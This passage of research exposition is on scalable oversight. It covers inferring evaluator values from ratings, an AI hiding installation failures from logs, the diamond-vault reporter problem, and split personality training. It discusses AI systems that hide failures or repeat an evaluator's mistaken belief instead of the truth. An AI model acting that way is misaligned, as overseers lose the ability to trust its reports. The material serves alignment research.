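A learner that knows he saw only the log can infer his values from his ratings. Let W be the value of a working installation and F the value of a failed one. When the log showed an error message, he knew the installation had failed and rated it 0, so F = 0. When the log was empty, he thought the installation had an 80% chance of working and rated it 8, so 0.8W + 0.2F = 8 and W = 10. His rating of 8 for the hidden failure was therefore an average over both possibilities, and the failure itself is worth 0 to him.

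This calculation assumes that he minds a failure equally whether or not the error shows. Without that assumption, a hidden failure has its own value, H, and the empty log gives only the equation 0.8W + 0.2H = 8. W = 10 and H = 0 satisfy it, but so do W = 8 and H = 8, in which case he would be happy for the AI to hide its failures. More ratings of the same two logs would not show which values are right.

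*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) deals with this by modelling the evaluator's concepts as well as his beliefs. His ontology maps each course of events to its features, such as whether the software works, and his feature beliefs are about which features lie behind an observation. The learner infers the value of each feature from his ratings, then applies those values to what actually happened. If "the software works" is the only feature he cares about, hidden and visible failures must have the same value, and the ambiguity disappears. The paper shows that this happens in general for belief models it calls complete.

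The learner still needs a belief model, and it can't get one from ratings alone, for the same reason that behaviour alone can't separate a person's aims from his mistakes. The paper proposes building the belief model from large pretrained models, relying on evidence that networks store many concepts as linear directions. The result has to cover the evaluator's belief model but doesn't have to match it exactly. The hope is that such a model will be easier to find than the evaluator's values.

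If a learner with the curse of knowledge knows about the hidden failure, it will assume that the evaluator suspected it too and mistake his high rating for approval. The correction therefore needs everything that goes into predicting his belief, including whether he read the log, whether he thought of the command that hid the failure, and what he concluded.

Even a perfect correction gives the learner only the evaluator's values. The learner now knows that the evaluator would object to a hidden failure, but the AI still has to tell him when one has occurred.

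### Asking for both reports

Suppose the owner asks the AI two questions every night: "Is the diamond there?" and "What would the guard conclude?" If the AI answers the first question as the guard would, it gives the same answer to both. An honest AI gives different answers whenever it knows that the guard is wrong.

Disagreements are useful because the owner can check them. Suppose the replies differ on 20 nights in 1,000, and on 19 of those he opens the vault and finds the diamond gone. The AI is plainly not repeating the guard's view. But the owner has learned little about the other 980 nights. A reporter that reasons as well as possible in human concepts would also contradict the guard over weakness number 9, but it would still answer "it's there" to both questions after an attack that relied on physics nobody understands.

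The two questions also differ in how well people can train the AI to answer them. Trainers can show the footage to a real guard and record his conclusion, even on nights when nobody knows what happened. They have correct answers about the diamond only when somebody knows the truth. If they stage some thefts that fool the guard, the two sets of labels will differ, and the AI will learn that the questions have different answers. But it may still answer the question about the diamond by predicting what the best-informed labeller would say. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility result leaves this possible even when every label is correct.

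Asking an AI more emphatically for the truth doesn't settle whose view it will give, because it learned what such requests call for from the same labels. Wording can still make a difference. When Farquhar and colleagues added an instruction to interpret questions literally before a set about common misconceptions, the unsupervised methods became more accurate on one of their models. But they had no principled way to choose this wording beforehand, and recognised it as better only because they had the answers.

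*Split Personality Training* (2026) assigns the two roles to different personas. The main model answers, and a second, "honest" persona reviews the answer. In the researchers' own manual tests, the honest persona reliably pointed out a model's political bias, and also responded to general questions that mentioned no particular fault. But people already knew about that bias, so the persona could have succeeded by saying what a well-informed critic would say. A harder test would use a fact that the main model can infer but its reviewers can't, such as the contents of a record that stays sealed until the persona has answered.
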